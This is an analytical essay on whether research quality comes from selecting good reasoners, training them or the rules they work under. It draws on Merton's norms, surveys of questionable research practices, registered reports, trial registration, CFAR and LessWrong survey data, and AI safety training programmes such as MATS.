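Scientists work under shared expectations and formal rules. If these make research more reliable, a field can produce better research without recruiting better reasoners or improving anyone's reasoning.

### Merton's norms and the Moon scientists

In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), Robert Merton described four norms that scientists feel bound by:

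- Universalism: scientists should judge a claim by impersonal standards, whoever makes it, and scientific careers should be open to anyone competent.
- Communism, in the sense of common ownership: discoveries belong to everyone, so scientists should publish them and expect only recognition in return.
- Disinterestedness: scientists should not bend their work to serve their own interests.
- Organised scepticism: scientists should suspend judgment until they have tested a belief against evidence and logic, even if other people hold it sacred.

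Merton thought fraud was almost absent from science, but he knew of no good evidence that science recruits unusually honest people. He argued that scientists have all kinds of motives, and that "a distinctive pattern of institutional control" sets them apart. Other experts, many of them rivals, can check a scientist's results, so cheating is a risky way to become famous. Scientists also absorb the norms to varying degrees and feel bad about breaking them.

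His explanation therefore combines an environment effect, like the one experimenters looked for among bankers, with a treatment effect. Scientists should become less careful wherever nobody checks their work if scrutiny matters most, but stay careful if conscience does. Merton seems to have put more weight on scrutiny, since he expected abuses wherever scientists deal mainly with a public that can't check their claims.

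A norm can exist even when people break it. At the start of the First World War, scientists on both sides dismissed the enemy's research as nationalistic and dishonest. Merton pointed out that this accusation makes sense only if science is supposed to be free of national bias. Counting violations therefore can't show whether the norms exist, though it can show how well they work.

Ian Mitroff questioned whether scientists want to be disinterested. He interviewed more than 40 scientists who took part in the Apollo missions, four times each over about three years, and asked them which colleagues were most likely to cling to a favourite theory about the Moon whatever the rocks showed. Mitroff reports in *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research* that nearly all of them laughed at the idea of the unbiased, dispassionate observer. They also defended commitment. Some said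 that each side of an argument needs an advocate, or nobody will present its evidence. Others said that only a committed person has the energy to get through years of technical and bureaucratic obstacles, or that colleagues ignore anyone who makes neutral statements.

Mitroff's *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974) concludes that science has counter-norms opposed to Merton's norms and seems to need both to be rational. Mitroff concedes that many of the scientists' reasons may be rationalisations. The field was also unusual. One scientist said that theorists dominated it because experimental work on the Moon had been impossible until two years earlier.

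The interviews conflict with Merton less than they seem to. The scientists distinguished partisanship from cheating, and one said that a good scientist will give up a theory if most of the evidence contradicts it. Merton claimed that institutions control scientists' motives, not that those motives are pure. A group of partisans can still find the truth by checking one another's work, unless they all favour the same theory.

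### Whether researchers follow the norms

Anderson, Martinson and De Vries surveyed 3,247 American scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health. They asked whether the scientists agreed with Merton's norms, whether they followed them, and whether other scientists did (BITSS, *How closely do we conform to Merton’s norms?*). *Normative dissonance in science* (2007) reports that the scientists endorsed the norms more than they said they followed them, and thought their colleagues followed them even less. On average, they thought other scientists' behaviour was closer to the counter-norms than to the norms. *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?* lists the counter-norms as secrecy, particularism (judging claims by who makes them), self-interestedness and dogmatism. Scientists who called their field competitive reported more counter-normative behaviour.

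Researchers' low opinion of their colleagues may be partly mistaken. Neuroscience News describes a survey of more than 11,000 researchers, in which 44% said they followed good research practice better than their peers and only 1% said they did worse. People who overrate themselves would think they behave better than their colleagues even if they didn't. The belief could still do harm, because a researcher who thinks everyone else ignores good practice may see little point in following it.

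Brooker and Allum (2024), in *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, examined whether researchers who believe in the norms behave differently. They analysed a survey that asked 39,699 researchers, mostly in Europe, how often they had engaged in eight questionable research practices over the past three years. These practices fall short of fraud, such as leaving out findings that weaken one's theory or reviewing a paper carelessly. Researchers who were one SD more committed to Merton's norms scored 0.15 SD lower on these practices. The difference is small, but commitment to the norms was one of the best predictors in the survey. Working somewhere that resembled a workplace with good integrity training made almost no difference.

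In Brooker and Allum's survey, differences between organisations accounted for less than 1% of the variation in questionable practices, and differences between countries for less than 2%. If each university had its own culture that strongly affected conduct, colleagues at the same university should have given more similar answers. But the survey identified organisations by email address, so a careful laboratory and a careless one at the same university counted as one organisation. The results also don't rule out a strong effect from something all universities share, such as pressure to publish.

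*Why researchers cut corners* (Brooker, 2026), a follow-up survey of 3,050 of these researchers, examined three of the norms separately. A one-SD increase in commitment to universalism or organised scepticism was associated with about 0.15 SD fewer questionable practices, compared with only 0.04 SD fewer for sharing findings. Pressure to publish was associated with 0.12 SD more. Personality had a weaker association, with conscientiousness linked to 0.07 SD fewer. This fits Merton's doubt that science depends on recruiting people of unusual character.

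Both surveys relied on researchers' own accounts. Someone who wants to look good will claim to believe in the norms and deny breaking them, which would produce a correlation between the two answers even if the norms had no influence. Researchers who break the norms may also persuade themselves that the norms are naive. And researchers may have been committed to the norms before they entered research, which would be another selection effect.

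### Whether teaching the norms works

Many universities and funders require courses in research ethics, often called training in the responsible conduct of research. Anderson and colleagues used the same American survey to compare scientists who had received such training with those who hadn't. *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research* (2007) reports mixed results:

| | Early-career scientists | Mid-career scientists |
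|---|---|---|
| Training in research ethics | More problematic handling of data | Less misuse of funds, corner-cutting and breaking of policies, if they had both separate courses and ethics teaching within other courses |
| Mentoring about ethics | Less problematic behaviour | Less breaking of policies |
| Mentoring about finances and professional survival | More problematic behaviour | No association reported |

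Training may not have caused any of these differences. People who have learned what counts as a problem may recognise and report more of their own. An ambitious student may seek out a mentor who talks about survival. The study tested eight categories of behaviour against several kinds of training and mentoring, so some associations may be due to chance. About half of the scientists didn't respond.

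Studies that test people before and after a course, or compare them with an untrained group, are somewhat better evidence. *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training* (Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues, 2022) combined 30 such studies and separated the results by what each study had measured.

| Outcome | Average gain | Number of results | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of rules and concepts | 0.64 SD | 28 | 1,086 |
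| Judgment about ethical problems | 0.41 SD | 23 | 803 |
| Noticing ethical problems | 0.42 SD | 13 | 407 |
| Attitudes | 0.46 SD | 6 | 184 |
| "Behaviour" | 0.69 SD | 5 | 121 |

The last row is the weakest evidence, though its result looks the most encouraging. It covers only 121 people, and its measure of "behaviour" includes what people planned to do and how confident they were that they could do it. The gain in judgment falls to 0.33 SD after an adjustment for studies that seem to be missing from the literature. Katsarov and colleagues also warn that studies without a control group may exaggerate the gains, especially in knowledge.

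Courses that discussed cases only intellectually, which many teachers consider the best method, improved judgment by 0.13 SD. Courses that also dealt with the emotions and pressures involved improved it by 0.63 SD. The comparison is only suggestive because the courses and students differed, but it resembles the finding from debiasing training that hearing about an error helps less than practising how to avoid it.

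In a later review, *Impact and Assessment of Research Integrity Teaching*, Crean, Gordijn and Kearns (2024) found mixed evidence on whether teaching improves behaviour. Thirteen publications had evidence that it does, and eight had evidence that it doesn't. Most studies relied on what people said about themselves. In one survey described in the review, 93% of participants believed they were honest and trustworthy, but 73% admitted that they had recently lied or cheated.

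The tests used to evaluate courses in responsible research conduct are often poor. *How is the Impact of Responsible Conduct of Research Education Evaluated?* (van Loon, Crean and colleagues, 2026) identifies 15 measures that concern research practice and have some evidence that they work, but only three have strong evidence. Courses teach people the rules, but nobody has shown convincingly that the people who take them do more honest research.

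### The same work before and after publication

Students sometimes follow the rules better than professionals do, so ignorance of the rules can't be the whole problem. Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Questionable and Responsible Research Practices in Psychology Master's Theses*, examined 300 theses from Tilburg University in the Netherlands. The theses had larger samples and more detailed reporting than published psychology papers. The students also reported fewer statistically significant results, which suggests they hid fewer failures. But statistical reporting errors were almost as common as in published work.

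Most of these students won't become researchers, so selection could explain some of the difference. But Augusteijn and colleagues also cite a study that avoids much of this problem by comparing dissertations with the journal articles based on them. Between the two versions, many authors dropped, altered or reversed hypotheses, or changed the data. The ratio of supported to unsupported hypotheses more than doubled.

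The authors still knew how to do research, but they now needed a journal to accept their work, and journals prefer positive results. By contrast, Augusteijn and colleagues found no relationship between the students' grades and any of the good or bad practices they measured. Students therefore had little to gain from a significant result, but careful methods didn't earn them better grades either.

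### How weak methods can spread without anyone intending it

In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath used a computer model to show what a preference for positive results could do to a whole field. It contains 100 laboratories and repeats the same steps many times:

1. Laboratories choose hypotheses to test, of which one in ten is true. A laboratory that puts more effort into each study gets fewer false positives but completes fewer studies.
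2. A laboratory that gets a positive result publishes it and earns a point. Negative results earn nothing.
3. An old laboratory closes. To replace it, the model picks a few laboratories at random and copies the one with the most points. The new laboratory uses almost the same methods as the one it came from, much as a successful professor's students take those methods to their first jobs.

A laboratory has a chance W of detecting a true effect and puts in effort e between 1 and 100. Its chance of a false positive is W / (1 + (1 − W)e), and its chance of starting a new study in each round is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e). The next table uses these formulas to compare two laboratories that both detect 80% of true effects.

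| | Careful laboratory (e = 75) | Careless laboratory (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in 100 rounds | 62.5 | 100 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| True findings published | 5 | 8 |
| False findings published | 3 | 60 |
| Share of published findings that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers, so other laboratories are far more likely to descend from it. Over many rounds, average effort falls and most published findings become false, even though nobody in the model cheats or decides to put in less effort.

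Smaldino and McElreath also let laboratories repeat one another's studies. The original laboratory lost 100 times as many points for a failed replication as it gained for a new finding. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Some careless laboratories escaped checking by luck and ended up with the most points, so the model copied them.

In this model, selection acts on practices rather than on people. Even if the scientists in every laboratory were equally honest and reasoned equally well, the field would still get worse. A course in research ethics would help only if its graduates kept their careful methods and still got jobs. The model also suggests that Merton trusted scrutiny by rivals too much, at least where replication is uncommon and scientists are rewarded more for publishing than for being right.

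A simulation can't show how strong this process is in practice. In the model, journals can't tell good studies from bad ones, hiring depends only on output, and scientists never change their methods after seeing them fail. Smaldino and McElreath also found that the statistical power of real studies in the behavioural sciences, their chance of detecting a real effect, hadn't improved in about 60 years despite repeated warnings that it was too low. The model would predict this, but habit or a lack of money for larger samples could also explain it.

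### What happened when the rules changed

If the preference for positive results is the cause, removing it should change what researchers report. Registered reports remove this preference. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis to a journal before they collect any data. Reviewers judge the plan, and a journal that accepts it commits to publishing the results whatever they are.

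In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Authors choose the format, so the difference isn't all due to the rule. Registered reports may attract unusually careful researchers, or people who expect a negative result and worry that no journal would take it otherwise. Many registered reports also repeat earlier studies that somebody doubted. Of the 71 registered reports, 41 were replications, and 39% of these supported the hypothesis. Of the 30 original studies, 50% did, still far below 96%.

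Self-selection also can't explain why so many of the ordinary papers reported positive results. Even if every hypothesis in them had been true, the studies would have needed 96% power to get that many positive results honestly. Augusteijn and colleagues put the power of a typical published psychology study at about 39%. Many negative results must therefore have gone unpublished or been turned into positive ones. The comparison is good evidence that ordinary publishing distorts the record, but weaker evidence of how much requiring everyone to use registered reports would change it.

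A compulsory rule leaves less room for self-selection. Around 2000, researchers running large American clinical trials had to start registering them publicly and declaring their main outcome in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the same government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%).

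This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. Ordinary care for heart disease had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an additional benefit, and researchers may already have found the treatments with the largest effects. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations and found that the share of trials using a placebo hadn't changed and that industry funding was unrelated to the results.

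The best evidence that the rule had an effect comes from the other outcomes in the later trials. In 12 of the 25, the treatment showed a significant benefit on a measure of heart disease other than the one researchers had declared. If researchers had still been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the data, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 trials (48 to 56%), depending on whether the two real successes were among the 12. That is close to the earlier 57%. Registration may therefore have greatly changed what researchers could claim while making little difference to what the treatments did or how well the researchers reasoned.

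Reformers have also tried to show that better practices produce findings that can be replicated. In 2023, John Protzko and colleagues reported in *High Replicability of Newly Discovered Social-Behavioural Findings Is Achievable* that four laboratories had used large samples, registered their studies in advance and shared their materials. When the laboratories repeated one another's studies, 86% of the attempts succeeded, which Protzko and colleagues attributed to these practices.

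*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. Contrary to what the paper stated, the team had not registered the analysis behind its main claim, and it had chosen some measures and analyses after seeing the data. It had also misdescribed what the project was originally meant to test. The retraction doesn't show that the practices fail. The study couldn't have shown that they caused the high success rate anyway, because it had no comparison group of laboratories that worked in the ordinary way. But some of the researchers were prominent advocates of registration, so knowing and believing in the rule hadn't been enough to make them follow it.

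### New rules for papers written with AI

Rules that worked when papers took months to write may not work when AI can write them quickly. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have adopted experimental rules for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference still allows authors and reviewers to use AI, but it has changed what authors must do:

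- They can submit at most five papers each.
- Their submissions are public and carry their names.
- They must provide a video in which one of them explains the work.

The limit reduces the reward for volume, and that reward drives the decline in Smaldino and McElreath's model. Making submissions public exposes authors to the scrutiny that Merton thought kept scientists honest, since anyone can see who submitted a bad paper, even if the committee rejects it. The video is meant to show whether an author understands the result, though the author could read out an explanation that an AI system wrote.

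The rules haven't kept the number of papers down. Recent editions of the conference had drawn about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. There might have been more without the limit. No one yet knows whether the rules have improved the papers or how well authors understand their own papers.

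## What is known about members of the rationalist and AI safety communities

The rationalist community formed around the aim of reasoning better, whereas most research fields teach reasoning as a by-product of teaching something else. The community grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog launched in 2006 by the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. In 2009 Yudkowsky founded the website LessWrong, where members study a long series of essays called the Sequences.

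AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophes, drew many of its early members from the rationalist community. It also adopted habits such as stating beliefs as probabilities, publishing changes of mind and inviting criticism. The connection was partly deliberate. According to *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about the risks of AI. In 2011 Anna Salamon, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, volunteered to look for a solution. This work led to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs rationality workshops.

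If these workshops greatly improve people's reasoning, AI safety may owe some of its standards to training. The evidence that they do is thin.

### What the workshops changed

In 2012 CFAR ran a small randomised trial, admitting 15 applicants to its early workshops and keeping 17 others as a control group. A year later, income, happiness and exercise showed no visible improvement. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys, a researcher at CFAR, reports that the trial did find significant gains in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they can solve their problems, but warns that a small trial with many outcomes is likely to produce some false positives.

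The trial was likely to detect only very large effects. With 15 people in one group and 17 in the other, a comparison of final scores has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 1 SD. The chance is only about 11% for an effect of 0.26 SD, the average for debiasing training, so the trial can't show that the workshops failed.

CFAR also tried to measure reasoning directly. Before the workshops, it interviewed applicants about intellectual topics and scored how well they reasoned. The scores turned out to be unreliable, so CFAR didn't repeat the interviews afterwards.

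The follow-up that Keys describes was larger but had no control group. Of 196 people who completed a survey shortly before a four-day workshop in 2014 or 2015, 135 completed another about a year later. The table shows some of the changes, in units of the spread among participants before the workshop.

| Measure | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning projects well and finishing them | +0.45 SD | Yes |
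| Finding emotions a help rather than a hindrance | +0.41 SD | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | +0.36 SD | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | +0.24 SD | Yes |
| Happiness | +0.19 SD | Yes |
| Solving a logic puzzle | +0.19 SD | No |
| Income | +0.05 SD | No |
| Hours of productive work | −0.10 SD | No |

All the significant gains were self-reported. Keys concedes that the workshops may have changed which answers sounded best to people, for example when asked whether they plan for obstacles.

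Without a control group, Keys had to look for indirect signs that people would have improved anyway. The time between the two surveys ranged from about six to eighteen months, and people with longer gaps hadn't improved more. That counts against steady personal growth as the explanation, but not against regression to the mean, since people who sign up when they feel stuck may recover within six months. To check for this, Keys asked CFAR staff whether participants tend to arrive at a high or a low point in their lives. The five who replied disagreed with each other, and all stressed that they were guessing.

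The survey also tested calibration and three reasoning errors. To avoid practice effects, Keys gave each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. Participants as a group showed no significant sign of miscalibration or of two of the errors, so the survey couldn't tell whether the workshop had reduced them. The remaining question was the logic puzzle:

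- Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George.
- Jack is married, and George is not.
- Is a married person looking at an unmarried person?

Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person, most people answer that they can't tell. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she isn't then Jack is looking at her. In the group tested before the workshop, 34% answered correctly, compared with 43% in the group tested afterwards. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +26 percentage points, so the workshop could have helped a lot or not at all.

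One result looks like selection. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong users, people who had attended a workshop believed 0.21 SD more strongly than others that they could change and improve. But Keys found no significant change in this belief over the year after a workshop, and participants already held it strongly before they arrived. Keys takes this as some evidence that the belief leads people to workshops, although the follow-up could have missed a real gain of that size.

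### Long-standing members answer better

LessWrong's own surveys reached far more people. *2012 Survey Results* reports 1,195 responses, roughly half from people who read the site without taking part. About 1,100 people answered at least one of five questions on reasoning errors. CFAR chose the questions and combined five signs of involvement into one score: how people used the site, how much of the Sequences they had read, how long they had been members, how other users had rated their posts, and whether they went to meetings.

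The table compares the least and most involved thirds with participants in earlier studies. It shows the share of each group that gave the correct answer or the one that suggests less bias.

| Question | Earlier study | Least involved third | Most involved third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? | 13% | 31% | 58% |
| Does a small or a large hospital have more days when over 60% of the babies born are girls? (The small one) | 22% | 75% | 93% |
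| $55 today or $75 in 60 days? ($75) | About 47% | 90% | 93% |
| Which of three migraine drugs? | No figure | 44% | 57% |

The fifth question tested anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. Respondents drew a random number from 0 to 999 and then guessed the height of the tallest redwood in feet. Among Americans, each increase of 100 in the random number raised the average guess by 14 feet. Earlier studies had found effects two to four times as large, but the most involved members were no more resistant to anchoring than the least involved.

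Even the least involved third did far better than the earlier participants, most of whom were students. Reading LessWrong occasionally is unlikely to have taught people that much, so the site probably attracts people who are already good at such questions.

The gap between the most and least involved members could come from learning. On the four questions in the table, people who had read nearly all of the Sequences gave the better answer 75% of the time, compared with 57% for people who had never heard of them. Intelligence doesn't seem to explain this gap. Adjusting for IQ and college entrance scores shrank it only from 27 points to 24 on the marriage puzzle and from 18 to 16 on the hospital question. But people reported their own scores, many reported none, and adjusting for an unreliable measure understates how much of the gap intelligence explains.

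The adjustment also does not account for interest. People who enjoy probability puzzles may read more of the Sequences and stay on the site longer. Long-standing members were also more likely to have seen the questions before, or to recognise what they were testing. One user remembered the marriage puzzle from an earlier LessWrong post.

The migraine question has a further problem. The most effective drug cost $250 a year more than the next best and prevented 20 more three-hour headaches. CFAR added a third drug, plainly worse than the cheaper of these two, as a decoy, because people tend to find an option more attractive when a similar but worse one is offered beside it. Choosing the most effective drug therefore suggested resistance to the decoy. But each extra headache prevented cost $12.50, so people who had learned on LessWrong to put a price on their time might choose that drug whether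 or not the decoy affected them.

Because the survey measured each person only once, it can't separate learning from selection and attrition. The workshop study used the same marriage puzzle and tested people before and after training, but its confidence interval includes both no effect and an effect nearly as large as the 27-point gap.

### Whether the techniques help in practice

In 2009, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the community's best-known writers, questioned how much practical value its techniques have for people who are already intelligent and scientifically literate, while accepting that clear thinking is useful. Alexander guessed that skill in the techniques correlated with worldly success at about 0.1. At that level, a person one standard deviation more skilled would be 0.1 standard deviations more successful on average, and differences in skill would account for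 1% of the variance in success.

Alexander gave several reasons for expecting so little:

- **Willpower.** Many people know what they should do and don't do it, so better decisions wouldn't help them much.
- **Ordinary competence.** People who are foolish about politics or religion often become quite careful about their own business.
- **Unconscious skill.** Good pool players don't calculate angles, and learning calculus wouldn't improve their game.
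- **Other causes.** Success also depends on things such as intelligence, social skills and appearance.

Alexander also raised the problem of selection. Many smart, successful people become interested in rationality, but Alexander couldn't think of anyone who had started out merely above average and become successful because of it. Members who claimed large benefits might be justifying the time they had spent.

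Several readers disagreed with Alexander about where the benefits would appear. One argued that the techniques are for big decisions, such as changing careers, which come up only every few months. Another answered that nobody can apply a skill to big decisions without practising it on small ones. A third said that people should use the techniques to change their automatic reactions in advance, so counting how often they stop to reason deliberately would miss most of the benefit. Yudkowsky's supporters could also point to AI work, where philosophical clarity has practical uses that it lacks in most jobs.

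These replies are plausible, but they make the benefit harder to measure. Neither workshop study found an increase in income, which fits Alexander's view. But a year is a short time for better decisions to affect income, and many participants weren't trying to earn more.

### The training programmes of AI safety

AI safety now has its own training programmes, most of which teach research skills rather than general reasoning. MATS pairs fellows with experienced researchers for a few months of supervised work. ARENA teaches the engineering skills needed for research on AI models, and BlueDot Impact runs courses for newcomers to the field. These and similar programmes have received at least $70 million.

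The rationalist and AI safety communities select people heavily. MATS has reported accepting about 15% of applicants, and says that many of those it rejects are already very capable researchers or engineers. Its volunteer mentors choose their fellows. ML4Good, which runs short training camps, doesn't always fill a fixed number of places. If 15 of 100 applicants meet its standard, it admits 15, and if 25 do, it may admit 25.

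Most published results concern what alumni went on to do:

| Programme | Published result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | 90% of alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security | The figure appears only in recruitment posts |
| BlueDot Impact | 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months | It doesn't define these roles or say how many graduates it counted |
| MATS | 78% of survey respondents said a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it | 46% of alumni responded, and "possibly" is a weak claim |

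None of these figures measures how much the programme helped. If 80% of a programme's alumni find work in the field, but 75% would have done so anyway, the programme raised their chances by 5 percentage points. Another programme with the same 80% rate would have raised its alumni's chances by 60 points if only 20% would have found such work without it.

There are signs that some alumni would have done well anyway. In the MATS survey, 30% said they would have taken part without being paid, and people this committed are likely to keep looking for a way into the field. An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp, one of the oldest programmes, noted that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so those who moved into research afterwards may not have needed it.

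A programme that only selects people can still be useful, because it saves employers time screening applicants. MATS says its main aim is to get talented people into the field sooner, and 24% of its alumni said it had brought a publication forward by at least a month. The head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has said that the organisation wouldn't exist without MATS. But none of this is evidence that MATS improved anyone's reasoning, and hiring an alumnus adds nothing to the field if the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good.

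A randomised trial, or a comparison with applicants who narrowly missed admission, could separate the effect of training from that of selection. A 2026 review of 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot and LASR Labs, found that none had published either kind of study or any other comparison group, and none had followed up its rejected applicants. ML4Good, which wasn't among the 17, has since published its own assessment, also without a comparison group, and plans to add one for its next cohort. According to MATS, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving has investigated the programme's impact in detail but hasn't published the results.

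Small cohorts make it hard to measure a programme's effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in employment from 50% to 70%, a simple comparison needs about 93 people in each group. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA about 30, so most programmes would have to combine several cohorts or pool their data with other programmes.

MATS objects to randomising for other reasons. It believes advanced AI may be only a few years away, so admitting weaker fellows for even one round could do lasting harm. It also objects that its mentors wouldn't accept people they hadn't chosen. The first objection is strongest where randomising would turn away outstanding applicants. It is weaker near the cut-off, where the ranking may be little better than chance. When one senior researcher looked back at early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, the two who had turned out strongest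 had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

Comparing applicants just above and below the cut-off would still not measure a programme's effect on its strongest participants, who matter most to some programmes. ML4Good expects the best three people in a cohort of 15 to achieve more than the other 12 combined, and no applicants who narrowly missed admission are comparable to those three. But the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so their achievements may greatly overstate the programme's effect.

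### A growing field that disagrees about basics

The AI safety field is taking in people quickly. An estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from its research programmes in 2026. Many won't find jobs in the field, and some will attend more than one programme, so this isn't an estimate of how much the field will grow. MATS now takes more than 100 fellows at a time, up from about 60.

The newcomers include experienced professionals as well as students. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals who were making a serious effort to enter the field and seven with leaders of organisations and people who work on recruitment. Such interviews can identify the obstacles that newcomers meet, but they cannot measure how common each background is or how well newcomers reason.

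It is hard to measure reasoning in AI safety by whether people reach the right conclusions, because researchers disagree about what those are. For example, some think that training AI models on human ratings of their answers has made AI safer, while others think it has sped up dangerous development. They may therefore disagree about whether a researcher's contribution to the method was an achievement or a mistake. Forecasts about AI are easier to judge, at least once the dates have passed.

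### Changing one's mind in public

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, practises the community's habits more openly than almost anyone. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the group's members, compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised this estimate to about 75%.

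The 65% comes from averaging over categories of prediction, and averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. The length of programming tasks that AI could complete grew almost exactly as fast as the group's original model predicted, but only 66% as fast as shown in a graph published with the scenario, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo disclosed all this themselves, which makes their grading easier to trust, although they were still grading their own predictions.

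Since then the group has changed its forecasts several times. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved the median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had changed little and that they were "somewhat more confident" because of better models.

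Less than three months later they made a much larger change. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%.

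Lifland and colleagues all now expect that by the end of 2027 a company would rather keep its AI systems that do research than the best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who previously expected the fastest progress of the group, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. The group explains which evidence changed their minds, looks for reasons their model failed and asks readers to point out mistakes.

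Publishing a revised forecast is good practice, and it shows that forecasters respond to evidence and are willing to admit it. But it isn't evidence that the new forecast is accurate, because they may have changed it by the wrong amount or even in the wrong direction. A forecaster who raises the probability of an event from 50% to 90% will get a better Brier score if it happens, but a much worse one if it doesn't.

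The failure in November is some evidence against the August model. An event with a 4% chance should happen about once in 25 times, so one surprise doesn't prove that a model is badly calibrated. But a rival who had given the same event 20% would have gained credibility relative to the group by a factor of five. METR's estimate is also uncertain. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before. AI's share of the acceleration would then be a factor of about 1.2, and the August model would have much less to explain.

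Lifland and colleagues support the new forecast with several methods, most of which point to 2027 or 2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because METR's estimate, or the recent speed-up it describes, affects several of them. If that estimate is too high, those methods will all be wrong.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of reactions to METR's report, includes the prominent researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who both expect very rapid progress. It also covers many sceptics, so the community hasn't simply adopted one view. But people who change their minds after reading the same report add little to the evidence in it, however many of them there are.

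This kind of agreement can also come from deference. A junior researcher may adopt an earlier date after checking METR's reasoning, or because Kokotajlo and Christiano adopted one, and the published forecast will look the same either way. To tell the two reasons apart, someone would need to ask researchers for their forecasts before they learn what the field's best-known figures think, and again afterwards.

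## What the evidence implies for recruiting, growth and standards in AI safety

AI safety organisations have to decide how many people to admit, how to choose them and what rules to set for them. The best policy depends on where a field's advantage in reasoning comes from.

| If the advantage comes mainly from | The field should | The main danger is |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Put its effort into finding and testing good reasoners | Growth that lowers the average |
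| Treatment | Admit more people and teach them well | Courses that raise test scores without improving research |
| Environment | Protect the feedback, review and rules that members work under | Newcomers who arrive faster than colleagues can pass on good habits |

The evidence is strongest for selection, because researchers have found that people entering philosophy, mathematics and economics already differ from others. But these differences mostly reflect who wants to join, so they don't show that an organisation can identify good reasoners from their applications. Teaching works for specific skills that people practise with feedback, though nobody has shown that it improves research. The evidence that environment matters is good for rules that limit what researchers can report, such as trial registration, and much weaker for workplace culture.

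### The cost of a larger intake

Suppose a programme ranks its applicants by a test and admits those above a cut-off. If test scores and ability both follow bell curves, then:

average ability of those admitted = validity × their average test score

Both averages are measured in SDs above the mean of all applicants. If the programme admits a share p of applicants, the average test score of those admitted is φ(z) / p, where z is the cut-off score and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve there. For the top 10%, z is 1.28 and the average score is 0.1755 / 0.10 = 1.75. The next table shows what the admitted group's average ability would be.

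| Share admitted | Average test score | Ability if validity is 0.3 | Ability if validity is 0.5 | Ability if validity is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.06 | 0.62 | 1.03 | 1.44 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 1.23 |
| 30% | 1.16 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

If the selection method has a validity of 0.5, admitting 30% of the same applicants instead of 10% lowers newcomers' average ability by about 0.30 SD. The average gain in the debiasing trials was almost as large, at 0.26 SD, but a short course would not necessarily make up the loss.

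However, the two figures are on different scales. The 0.30 is in standard deviations (SDs) of research ability among applicants, while the 0.26 is in SDs of students' scores on particular bias tasks. Learning to ignore sunk costs improves only one small part of research, so a gain of 0.26 on those tasks might raise research ability by only a few hundredths of an SD. The effect of a course may also fade, whereas a difference in ability at entry probably lasts. A small programme can teach the same course, so training is a reason to admit more people only if the programme can still teach them well.

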